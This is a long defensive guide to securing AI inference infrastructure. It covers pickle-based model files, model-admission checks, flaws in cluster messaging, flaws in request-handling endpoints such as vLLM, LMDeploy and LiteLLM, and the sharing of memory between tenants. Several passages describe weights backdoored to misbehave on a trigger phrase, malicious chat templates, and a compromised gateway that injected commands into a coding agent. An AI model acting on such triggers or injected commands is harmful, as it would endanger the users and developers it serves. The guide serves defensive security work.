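Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format for model weights, in 2022. A safetensors file contains numbers and a table that describes them, and it has no way to name a function. Kellas and colleagues cite independent security audits that support the format's safety. The loader also rejects a file if the declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program as Mir2k did with GGUF. Using safetensors is a better defence against malicious pickles than scanning them, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the attack.

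Safetensors protects only the weight file. Many repositories keep an older pickled copy next to the safetensors version, and a program may load that copy instead. Using safetensors also doesn't change how the configuration and Python files work, or remove the chat template, which is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

The weights themselves can also be harmful. Someone may have trained the model to give wrong answers or write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. The file would look like any other set of numbers, and ordinary tests probably wouldn't include the phrase. Düzgün also points to research from 2021 that hid malware in the least important digits of the weights, where it does nothing unless another program extracts it.

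### How scanners miss malicious files

Most pickle scanners check the functions named in a file against a list of forbidden or permitted names, without running the file. Lists of forbidden names are hard to complete because Python libraries contain many harmless-looking functions that pass their input to a dangerous one. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 functions that an attacker could use this way. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

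Liu, Meng and their co-authors also found 22 ways in which five common libraries load pickles, some of them from inside archives or compressed files, and all the scanners missed 19 of these. Other files made the scanners stop with an error before finishing. A provider should therefore treat a file as unsafe if its scan doesn't finish.

Lists of permitted names catch more attacks, but they can also produce many false alarms. Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 malicious files and 3,000 popular models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged:

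| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Checks names without loading the file | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Checks names without loading the file | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Checks names and traces how the file uses them | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| `weights_only` | Blocks names outside a short list during loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

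The researchers designed these files to evade scanners, and each one works only if the victim also installs a package or downloads an extra file. PickleScan catches simpler attacks, including all five examples of an older trick that hides one pickle behind another. ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to run the file, so it needs an isolated machine. Malicious code may also stay inactive if it detects monitoring.

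Hugging Face runs several scanners on the models it hosts and shows the results to users. None of them flagged the ShadowPickle file with the replaced `OrderedDict`. The account behind the fake model of 24 November uploaded a second model, without any weights, five hours later. That model drew no warning because it contained no pickle to scan. Warnings can also be wrong. Hugging Face's scanner marks some contents of a popular flair model as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues reviewed the file by hand and found it harmless.

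Kellas and colleagues propose replacing the single list with one for each library. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. But someone has to prepare a list for each library, and an attacker might still misuse the functions on it.

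### Conversion, signatures and an internal registry

If a model is available only as a pickle, the provider can download it on one machine, then load it and save the weights as safetensors on another that has no network connection or credentials. Malicious code in the pickle may still run, but there is nothing to steal and no way to send data out. The fake model of 24 November uploaded stolen data to Hugging Face itself, so a connection to that site alone would have been enough to let the data out.

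The provider then copies out only the safetensors file and erases the conversion machine. Malicious code that runs during the conversion could still tamper with the weights or attack the software that isolates the machine. Conversion makes the new file safe to load, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behaves well.

A digital signature addresses a different risk, that someone has changed the files since the publisher released them. The publisher calculates a hash of each file, a short value that changes whenever the file does, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the files against the list. But an attacker can also sign a malicious model, so a signature helps only if the provider already trusts the signer and did not get the public key from the same page as the model. The signature should also cover the configuration, code and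 template, because an attacker can do harm without changing the weights.

Providers can also review and sign models themselves, keep the approved files in an internal registry, and have their servers load models only from there. This prevents a developer from putting an unreviewed download into service, and it gives the provider a list to search when a new flaw appears. However, the servers will still load a malicious file if the review misses it, and anyone who can write to the registry or use the signing key can bypass the checks.

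### Admitting a public model

Suppose the company with the leave-policy chatbot wants to use a public reranking model. The repository contains a safetensors file, an older `.bin` copy, a `config.json` with an `auto_map` entry, a Python file and a chat template. The company could check it in this order:

1. **Confirm the publisher and fix the version.** An employee follows a link from the developer's own website, notes the commit, and downloads the files without loading them. This catches lookalike accounts and prevents the publisher from swapping the files later.
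2. **Run the scanners.** A warning stops the process until someone can explain it. A clean result catches nothing further, so the remaining checks still apply.
3. **Delete the pickles.** The company keeps the safetensors file and removes the `.bin` copy. This eliminates every pickle attack, including those that scanners miss. If there were only a `.bin` file, the company would convert it first.
4. **Read the configuration and the code.** A programmer looks for `auto_map`, references to other repositories and lists of packages to install. If the current version of Transformers supports the design, the company can delete the `auto_map` entry and the Python file. This check would have caught the fake model of 24 November.
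5. **Read the template.** The programmer compares it with the template of the original model and looks for commands, web addresses and conditions that depend on the user's words. This catches the attacks that Düzgün found.
6. **Load the model on an isolated machine.** The company uses patched software and tries every function it plans to offer, including reranking, while recording new processes and attempted connections. This can catch an attack on the file reader, or code that the earlier checks missed.
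7. **Test the answers.** Employees check how well the model ranks the company's own documents. This catches a broken or crudely altered model, but probably not one with a secret trigger.
8. **Sign the files and add them to the registry.** The production servers verify the signature each time they load the model, which catches any later change.

The same checks apply to each new version, even if the weights have not changed. A company that approved a Mir2k model's template before 26 November and then updated automatically would have received the malicious one.

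## Securing the traffic between the machines of an inference cluster

NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains how to serve a compressed version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The weights take up about 464 GB, but the GPU in each of NVIDIA's machines has 252 GB of memory, so the tutorial uses vLLM to run about half of the model on each of two connected machines. Users see one server because one machine receives every request and returns every answer. The two machines also exchange data on other ports, which require no login by default, even if the public port has a password.

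### What the machines send each other

NVIDIA's cluster uses tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of the model across the GPUs. Each GPU calculates part of a layer's result, and the GPUs then combine the parts, usually twice per layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs about 160 exchanges per token. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a group of whole layers, and data parallelism runs several copies of the model and divides the requests among them.

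Some operators use disaggregated serving, in which one group of machines reads prompts and another generates the replies. The first group has to send its KV cache to the second. Singh calculated that the cache for Llama-3-70B takes 327,680 bytes per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 3.3 GB.

Besides these large blocks of numbers, the machines send small control messages, such as which request to process next. According to a GitHub advisory about vLLM's cache-transfer service, the GPUs exchange the cache through one channel, and the main processors exchange control messages as Python objects through another. When systems use pickle, it is usually for the control messages.

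PyTorch's developers left out logins for speed, but speed is a weaker explanation for the use of pickle, because a slightly slower format would probably make little difference for small control messages. Orca Security, a cloud security company, offers the simpler explanation that pickle is convenient. It can save almost any Python object without the developer first describing its structure, which helps when a project changes quickly.

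### ShadowMQ

ZeroMQ is a library that programs use to send each other messages. Its Python version includes a function called `recv_pyobj`, which receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The word "pickle" is not in the function's name, so a developer can easily miss the danger.

In 2024, the security company Oligo found this function in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Llama Stack called the function on a socket, or connection point, that was open to the network and had no login, so anyone who could reach the socket could run code on the server (CVE-2024-50050). *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve.

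Developers had copied some of this code directly. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects. The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. The Hacker News calls the Llama Stack flaw the root cause, but it was only the first one Oligo found, and Meta may not have written it first. Some teams may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

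The projects repaired the flaw in different ways:

| Software | Response by November 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | JSON instead of pickle | Messages can no longer carry code |
| Modular Max Server | msgpack, a compact data format, instead of pickle | Messages can no longer carry code |
| TensorRT-LLM | Message authentication, in version 0.18.2 | The server rejects messages from senders without the key |
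| vLLM | A new default engine | The old engine still has the flaw |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Some routes stayed open |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | The flaw remained |

TensorRT-LLM's fix uses a secret key that the cluster's processes share. The sender calculates a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver checks the code before unpickling the message. An attacker needs the key to produce a valid code, so the check doesn't protect against an attacker who controls a process that holds it.

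The vLLM flaw let an attacker who took over the primary machine take over the secondary ones too. According to *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, the secondary machines connected to the primary and unpickled whatever it sent. An attacker on the local network could also take over the secondary machines by redirecting the traffic and posing as the primary.

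CVELogic's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* describes a milder problem with the same connection. The primary's socket was open on every network interface and sent its internal data to anyone who connected. The data was of no use to an attacker, but an attacker could slow the cluster down by opening many connections without reading the messages.

Sarathi-Serve is a research framework, so a provider should not assume that anyone has fixed it since. Before using it, a programmer should search the code for `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads`. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Lumelsky says only that some clearly belonged to inference servers, so the number vulnerable to this attack is unknown.

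### More pickles in 2026

SGLang's fixes were incomplete. In February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca Security discovered two more sockets that unpickled messages from anyone. One serves SGLang's image-generating models (CVE-2026-3059), and the other carries data between machines in a form of disaggregated serving (CVE-2026-3060). Both features are optional, and an ordinary text-only server opens neither socket.

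An operator could easily overlook the first socket. On startup, the image server also launches a message broker on the next port number, so a server on port 8000 has a broker on 8001. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it and the broker listened on every interface.

SGLang's maintainers did not respond to the reports, so CERT/CC wrote a patch. The patch made the broker accept only local connections by default, which would have stopped attacks from other machines. It also introduced msgpack, but the program fell back to pickle when it couldn't read a message as msgpack, so an attacker's pickle would still run. Orca Security considered this fallback acceptable only as a temporary step, and only if the broker was also restricted to local connections.

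The flaws became public on 12 March without an official fix. CERT/CC has since updated its notice to say version 0.5.10 fixes both. But Orca had counted more than 20 uses of `pickle.loads` in SGLang's code, and another vulnerable socket turned up in July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) places it in a backup feature for models whose specialised parts, called experts, run on different GPUs. Operators who don't need that feature should leave it off.

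KTransformers, another inference program, had the same kind of flaw twice. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* describes an open scheduler socket in versions up to 0.5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes one in versions up to 0.6.3. An operator who updated after the first report could still have been vulnerable until the developers released the later fix.

In August, `recv_pyobj` itself reappeared in LMDeploy, nearly two years after Meta removed it from Llama Stack. *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, an advisory from VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software flaws, explains that LMDeploy checked each message's type only after unpickling it. A caller could also tell the server which address to collect messages from. Because the server made the connection itself, limiting the addresses it listened on would not have prevented the attack. *CVE-2026-76850*, a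 guide to the repair, says version 0.16.0 replaces pickle with JSON. Until they update, operators can require a key for the request that supplies the address, since LMDeploy does not require one by default.

LMCache, which lets several inference processes share KV cache data, had a flaw that was easier to exploit. JFrog disclosed it (CVE-2026-105192) on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that attackers could run code by sending one message to the cache server. LMCache already used msgpack, but msgpack allows custom data types, and LMCache decoded one of them with pickle. Checking whether a program uses a safe format therefore includes checking its custom types.

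By default, the LMCache server accepted connections only from its own machine, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on many machines, made it listen on every network interface. The official container also ran the program as root, the account with full administrator rights. An operator who copied the example could have given anyone on the network root access inside the container.

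LMCache's developers had released a fix by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 accepts only a fixed list of data types, no longer runs its containers as root, and changes the example to use local connections. It also changes the message format, so operators will probably need to update the cache server and its workers together. JFrog did not explain how to tell whether someone had already attacked a server. An operator who left the default port, 5555, open to untrusted machines should consider rebuilding the server and replacing its keys.

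### Memory errors in llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp can also spread a model over several machines, and it does so without pickle. An optional program called the RPC (remote procedure call) server carries out calculations for another machine. It listens on port 50052 and has no login.

*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw that VulnCheck disclosed on 26 November (CVE-2026-137567). One server operation copies a tensor to another place in memory. The server normally checks that the destination lies within the memory reserved for tensors, but it skipped this check if the destination tensor had no elements. An attacker could ask the server where that memory was and then make it copy data outside that area, which could crash the server or run the attacker's code.

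The flaw affects only machines that run the RPC server on builds b11450 to b12657. Build b12658, released two days before the disclosure, fixes it. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no public exploit and no known attacks.

The RPC server has a long record of similar mistakes. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) describes one that let attackers write to any memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* covers a flaw that made the server skip its checks when a different value was zero. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes a server that kept using memory after releasing it. The developers fixed all three, but Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) records another report that GitHub closed automatically because nobody had responded.

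llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and tells operators never to run it on an open network. Its record suggests they should take that literally, even with the latest build.

### What each defence stops

These cases make it possible to compare the usual defences:

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only on a private address | Most connections from other networks | Machines on the private network; software that ignores the setting |
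| Firewall rules | Connections from machines that are not on the list | Attacks from permitted machines |
| A separate network | Connections and eavesdropping from outside the cluster | Attacks from a captured machine in the cluster |
| Message authentication | Forged or altered messages | A sender who has the key; eavesdropping |
| Encryption with certificates | Eavesdropping, alteration and impostors | A captured machine with a valid certificate |
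| A data-only format | Messages that carry code, whoever sends them | Memory errors; harmful commands that the program accepts |

Of these defences, only the data-only format still helps when the attacker already controls a machine in the cluster, but the software's developers have to build it in, because an operator cannot easily add it. The network defences work against flaws that nobody has found yet. An operator needs both, and should set up the network defences first because they don't require waiting for a patch.

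The table makes encryption look easier to add than it is. ZeroMQ has an encrypted mode, but the inference software has to support it. A VPN can encrypt ordinary traffic without changes to the software, but it slows the traffic somewhat. NVIDIA's two machines, however, use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads and writes the other machine's memory without involving its operating system. This traffic generally bypasses ordinary firewalls and VPN programs on the machines. A separate network is therefore the most practical protection for such a cluster.

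### What vLLM asks of the operator

vLLM's security guide mostly relies on the network. It asks operators to:

- put the cluster's machines on a dedicated, isolated network;
- set `VLLM_HOST_IP`, the address for traffic between machines, to a specific address instead of leaving the default;
- block all incoming connections except those to the public port, and open internal ports only to trusted machines;
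- keep the optional gRPC interface private, because it has no login or encryption and lets callers run the model or pause it;
- keep vLLM's cache directories private, because vLLM loads files from them without checking who wrote them, and some of the formats can run code.

The firewall rule also applies to a vLLM server on a single machine, which may still open PyTorch's port on every interface.

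### A two-machine cluster

Suppose the company with the leave-policy chatbot runs GLM-5.3 on two machines, A and B. Each has one connection to the office network and another to a private link that joins only A and B. On each machine, the company sets `VLLM_HOST_IP` to that machine's address on the private link. The company's gateway runs on a third machine in the office network.

| Machine and port | Purpose | Who should reach it |
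|---|---|---|
| A, 8000 | Users' requests | The gateway |
| A, 29500 | Coordination for data parallelism | B, if the company uses it |
| A and B, 14579 | KV cache transfer | The other machine, if the company uses it |
| A and B, varying ports | PyTorch and control messages | The other machine |
| A and B, 5555 | LMCache as a shared server | The other machine, if the company uses it |
| A and B, 22 | Remote administration | The administrators' machines |
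| gRPC port | Alternative interface for running and controlling the model | Nobody; the company leaves it off |

The varying ports are the hardest to control. In *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a vLLM forum discussion, a user listed the ports on a running server, and one internal process was listening on port 55381 on every interface. A reply explains that vLLM chooses such ports as it runs and doesn't expose them for external access. The reply describes their intended use, but because this port was open on every interface, other machines could still have connected unless a firewall blocked them. Red Hat's *Environment variables* lists a setting, `VLLM_PORT`, that fixes the communication port, but the company running the cluster would still have to check for other ports.

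Writing separate firewall rules for each network connection is simpler. On the office connection, A accepts port 8000 from the gateway and port 22 from the administrators, and B accepts only port 22 from the administrators. Both reject everything else. On the private link, A and B accept each other's traffic on any port, so the rules keep working when vLLM picks a new port.

They also block traffic that using a private address alone does not keep out. By default, Linux accepts traffic for any of a machine's addresses on any of its connections. Someone in the office could therefore reach a program that listens only on A's private address by sending traffic for that address to A's office connection.

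The company should also restrict outgoing connections, because a flaw in LMDeploy made the server contact the attacker. NVIDIA's setup needs access to Hugging Face and several package sites for downloads. Once the model is in place, A and B no longer need internet access and can get approved models and updates from the company's own registry.

The company can test the result after the model has loaded:

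1. On A and B, an administrator runs `ss` to list the open ports and explains each one.
2. From an employee's laptop, the administrator scans all ports on both office addresses. None should answer.
3. The same scan from the gateway should find only port 8000 on A.
4. From the gateway, the administrator adds a temporary route to A's private address through the office network, and scans that address too. No internal port should answer.
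5. From B, the administrator confirms that the model still works and that B cannot connect to an outside website.

The scans matter even more if vLLM runs in Docker, because Docker can route traffic around the firewall rules, as it does with Ollama. The company should repeat the scans after every update, since a new version may open additional ports.

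## Securing the interface that receives users' requests

The firewall rules for an inference cluster leave one port open, because users' requests have to arrive somewhere. The server behind that port does several things before the model sees a request:

1. It checks the caller's key, if the operator has set one.
2. It downloads any images or videos that the request links to.
3. It decodes them, which means unpacking the compressed files into pixels.
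4. It puts the conversation into the model's chat template.
5. It reserves memory and adds the request to a queue.

At each step, the server handles data that a stranger chose. Images and videos add the most work. *E-P-D 분리 서빙* (2026), a Korean summary of a post by NVIDIA engineers, explains that a vision model also has to turn the pixels into embeddings before the language model can start. Plain text can also cause failures. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in its packages, lists a vLLM flaw that let a text prompt crash a worker process by imitating the template's image markers.

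### Checking the key

vLLM accepts requests without a key unless the operator sets one, and setting one has not always been enough. A web address includes a path, which selects one of the server's functions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that attackers could reach a serious flaw in vLLM's video processing through the path `/invocations` even when the operator had set a key.

NixOS also lists a flaw that let callers skip vLLM's key check in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. The flaw arose partly because Starlette, a web framework vLLM uses, relied too heavily on the web server beneath it. An operator who tested the key check with an ordinary request would have seen the request refused and assumed the server was secure.

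### Fetching a linked image

LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, downloaded images from whatever address a request contained. It didn't check whether the address was inside the operator's network, so a user could make the server contact internal services, an attack called server-side request forgery (CVE-2026-33626).

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) shows how little time operators had to react. GitHub added the LMDeploy flaw to its main advisory page on 21 April 2026, and somebody attacked Sysdig's decoy server 12 hours and 31 minutes later. LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory on their project page on 18 April, so the attacker may have had three and a half days. Sysdig found no published exploit, but the advisory named the function and the missing check. Sysdig suggests that attackers could use a language model to turn such an advisory into an attack, but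 gives no evidence that this attacker did.

The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. The first tried to reach Amazon's metadata service, which gives programs on a cloud machine temporary credentials for the owner's account. Others checked for databases and an administration page on the same machine, and one contacted an outside address to test whether the server could reach the internet. Another tried to disconnect two parts of an LMDeploy cluster through a control path that required no login by default.

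LMDeploy 0.12.3 blocks all the addresses that the attacker tried on the machine and its metadata service. Sysdig considers requiring IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, the most worthwhile protection against this kind of flaw. IMDSv2 gives credentials only to a program that has first requested a token, which an image download can't do. This works only if operators switch off the older version. It doesn't protect databases on the machine, which need their own logins.

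### Decoding a video

In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed two flaws that together let an attacker take over a server by sending it a link to a video (CVE-2026-22778).

The first flaw revealed where vLLM kept its data in memory. Operating systems place data at random memory addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which address to target. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, the Pillow image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the official record of the flaw, estimates that this leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight.

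OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the second flaw, a memory corruption bug, to FFmpeg, a video decoder inside the OpenCV library that vLLM uses. A video can consist of JPEG2000 images, which store brightness and colour separately. The decoder reserves a large area of memory for brightness and smaller areas for colour, and a table in the file specifies which data belongs where. FFmpeg followed the table without checking that the data would fit, so an attacker could forge a table that made it write the brightness data into a colour area and over whatever came next in memory. If that included the address of a function the program was about to call, the attacker could replace the address to run a command.

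vLLM 0.14.1 removes memory addresses from error messages and uses a repaired version of OpenCV. Versions from 0.8.3 up to that release are vulnerable, but only on servers that run a video model. OX Security's headline about millions of servers is therefore doubtful. It cites three million downloads a month, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. MITRE's record listed no known attacks on 3 February, but that was only a day after the disclosure.

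### Error messages that help an attacker

An attack on NVIDIA Triton also began with an error message. Triton can run a model in a separate Python process and exchange data with it through a shared memory area with a long random name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an oversized request produced an error message containing this name.

Triton also lets users name an area of shared memory for it to read inputs from and write results to, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. However, Triton accepted the name of its own internal area. An attacker who had learned that name could read and change the data inside, and use that access to take over the server.

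On its own, the leaked name looks like a minor problem. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of flaws, lists only possible "information disclosure". Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a patch on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*. Version 25.07 fixes the three flaws in the chain and 14 others, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*.

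### Requests that use up memory

An attacker can also stop a server without taking it over by sending a compressed image that uses up its memory when unpacked. A single-colour image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels can fit in a file smaller than 10 MB but takes up 7.5 GB once unpacked, at three bytes per pixel. By default, the Python imaging library Pillow warns about images above roughly 89 million pixels and refuses those more than twice that size.

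vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of image-reading models from NVIDIA, changed Pillow's limit for the whole program when it started. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, explains that a caller without a key could then exhaust the server's memory with a crafted image (CVE-2026-116177). The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. Ferris presents the fix as new in late October, but an August record of another vLLM flaw already mentions version 0.26.0. Operators who update regularly probably had the repair before they heard about the problem.

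Three other vLLM flaws came from limits that were late, incomplete or missing:

- **Audio.** vLLM limited uploads to 25 MB but read the whole file into memory before checking its size, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes.
- **Video frames.** vLLM normally took 32 frames from a video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) describes a second way to send frames that skipped this limit, so one request could contain thousands. Version 0.19.0 fixed it.
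- **Prompts.** One request could contain any number of separate prompts, and vLLM reserved resources for each. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) names 0.26.0 as the first version with a fix.

LMDeploy has a similar problem. OffSeq reported on 26 November 2026 that, in versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0, callers can use one of the control paths to exhaust the server's memory without logging in. Seven months earlier, the attacker on Sysdig's decoy had tried another of LMDeploy's control paths.

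### Gateways

A gateway holds keys for many services, so one successful attack can expose all of them. LiteLLM had several serious flaws in 2026:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Run code on the gateway | LiteLLM 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands with any valid gateway key | LiteLLM versions after 1.83.6 |
| CVE-2026-48710 ("BadHost") | Get past the login in some configurations | Starlette 1.0.1 |
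| CVE-2026-59822 | Open a session with a made-up key | LiteLLM 1.84.0 |

armor1's *CVE-2026-35030 (CVSS 9.4)* reports a severity score of 8.7 for the first of these. CVE-2026-42271 involves MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. LiteLLM starts some tools by running a command on its own machine, and its functions for previewing a new tool let the caller supply that command.

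Researchers first thought an attacker needed a valid key to exploit CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that the security company Horizon3.ai got around this requirement by combining the flaw with BadHost, a flaw in Starlette, which LiteLLM also uses. Starlette did not properly check the line in a web request that names the website, so a forged name could get a caller past the login. Operators therefore have to check their versions of both Starlette and LiteLLM. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* (2026) noted evidence of attacks using CVE-2026-42271 on 8 June.

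CVE-2026-59822 came from a fallback in LiteLLM's login code. When LiteLLM failed to verify a key, it could treat the key as a login token for another service and let the request continue (OSV, *CVE-2026-59822*, 2026). *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of internet-facing gateways. Wiz also found that logged-in users could run code with full administrator rights through a feature for writing custom content checks (CVE-2026-59821).

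Many attackers wouldn't need to exploit a software flaw. LiteLLM's example administrator key is "sk-1234", and The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234"* (2026) reports that 294 of the 3,074 gateways Wiz scanned accepted it.

Administrator access is particularly dangerous because LiteLLM lets administrators add tools that run as programs on the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a design choice that the patches leave in place. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Its researchers also used a compromised gateway to insert commands into the model's replies to a coding agent. They gained control of the developer's machine after the developer typed only "hello". In October, Woollacott's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (2026) reported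 further flaws and advised users to patch immediately. Updates also carry a risk, since attackers had published malicious LiteLLM packages in March.

Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway that probably began with CVE-2026-42271 and BadHost. The attackers first searched the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These can include keys to model providers, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. They then used the database password to copy more keys, installed software to mine cryptocurrency, and added their own login key so they could return.

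In a second case, attackers modified RAGFlow, a program for building RAG systems, so that it sent them every provider key entered afterwards. If the owner had replaced the keys without first cleaning the machine, the attackers would have received the new ones too. Microsoft couldn't tell which flaw they had used, but several days before they ran any code, somebody had made the server fetch an outside address, which an alert could have caught. In the third case, attackers broke into Kestra, a tool for automating tasks, and read the environment variables of other containers on the same machine.

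Microsoft sells software to detect such attacks, and three cases are too few to show how common they are. But eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) also reports sustained attacks on LiteLLM, which Wiz's decoys recorded over 90 days.

### Defences and their costs

Attackers can start within hours of an advisory, so an operator needs protection that works before a patch is installed. The defences below are in rough order of effect:

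| Defence | What the operator does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Login in front of every path | Adds a proxy that refuses requests without a valid key | A small delay on each request; accounts to manage |
| Allowed list of addresses | Lets the server fetch media only from named sites | Users have to upload pictures from other sites |
| Sandboxed decoding | Unpacks media in a separate process without keys or network access | Time to copy the decoded media; extra setup |
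| Limits on size and time | Caps uploads, pixels, frames, prompts and running time | The server refuses some large files and cuts off some long answers |
| Generic error messages | Gives users a reference number and keeps the details in a private log | Customers need more help to find their own mistakes |
| Low privileges | Runs the server without administrator rights or control of other containers | Features that start other programs may stop working |
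| Blocked outgoing traffic | Permits connections only to listed destinations | Somebody has to update the list for each new service |
| Short-lived keys | Replaces keys automatically every few hours or days | If the renewal system fails, the service can stop |

The proxy should block every path that the application doesn't use. A chatbot may need only `/v1/chat/completions`, and blocking the rest stops requests from reaching `/invocations`, LMDeploy's control paths and LiteLLM's tool previews. To test this, an operator sends requests to every path, first without a key and then with a made-up one. The proxy should refuse them all. A login doesn't stop an attacker who has an account, so the other defences still matter.

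A list of allowed domains can fail if a permitted site redirects the server to an internal address. In vLLM, operators can set the list with `--allowed-media-domains` and block redirects with `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`. They can test the list by sending the inference server a link to an image on a web server they control but have not listed. If the web server's log shows a visit from the inference server, the list isn't working.

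Sandboxed decoding takes more work because the sandbox has to pass the unpacked data to the inference server, and 32 frames of high-definition video unpack to about 200 MB. Separating the work doesn't always slow a service down, though. *E-P-D 분리 서빙* reports that in NVIDIA's tests, moving image processing to separate workers cut the wait for the first token by up to 93% under some conditions and increased it under others. These workers count as a sandbox only if their permissions are restricted. If a service needs only text, its operators can make vLLM reject media by setting `--limit-mm-per-prompt` to 0 for every other type of input, though the GitHub Advisory Database (2025) notes that this defeats the purpose of running a model that can read images.

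A proxy can refuse a large upload before the inference server reads it, which would have stopped the oversized audio files, but it can't easily recognize a small file that unpacks into a huge image. Limiting the decoding process's memory helps with such files, because the operating system stops that process when it exceeds the limit and the rest of the server keeps running.

The right rules for outgoing traffic depend on the component. The two-machine cluster could run without internet access, but a gateway has to reach its model providers. Amazon's network firewall rules, called security groups, don't filter requests to the metadata service, so operators need the IMDSv2 setting as well. Microsoft recommends filtering and logging domain-name lookups, which attackers can use to send out small amounts of data.

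The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) shows the danger of long-lived keys. Nobody had revoked a leaked master key, and attackers used it to steal access tokens and publish a malicious software release. Microsoft advises giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit and keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. An attacker who controls the gateway may still be able to request keys from the store, but stolen keys stop working sooner if they are short-lived.

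## Keeping the users of a shared inference server apart

A shared inference server processes different customers' requests in the same memory and often in the same batch. One customer's valid requests can therefore stall everyone else's, and response times can reveal what another customer asked.

### What the requests share

Servers process requests in batches because a GPU can often generate a token for each of many requests in little more time than for one. At each step, the server generates one token for every request in the batch, removes finished requests and adds waiting ones. A request that slows a step therefore delays all the others in the batch. The size of the batch can also affect the answers, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the size changes, and the resulting rounding differences can decide between two almost equally likely tokens.

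Prefix caching lets a request reuse KV cache data from an earlier request with the same opening text. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how it works:

1. vLLM divides the prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens each.
2. For each block, it calculates a hash from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before.
3. It looks for the same hashes among the stored blocks, reuses the data for those it finds, and calculates the rest.
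4. It stores each new block once the block is full, so that later requests can reuse it.

Each hash depends on all the text before it, so two prompts share blocks only up to the first difference. If they differ in the fifth token, they share no blocks, however similar the rest is. The hash doesn't normally include the customer's identity, so if two customers send the same opening text, the second gets a faster reply because of the first.

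Customers may also share a base model through LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves. The server keeps one base model in memory, loads adapters as needed, and mixes requests for different adapters in one batch. Each batch has room for only a few adapters, so customers compete for places. Data calculated with one adapter is wrong for another, so vLLM includes the adapter's identifier in the hash. A new adapter can change the model's behaviour, and vLLM warns operators not to let untrusted users load adapters on a running server, which is disabled by default.

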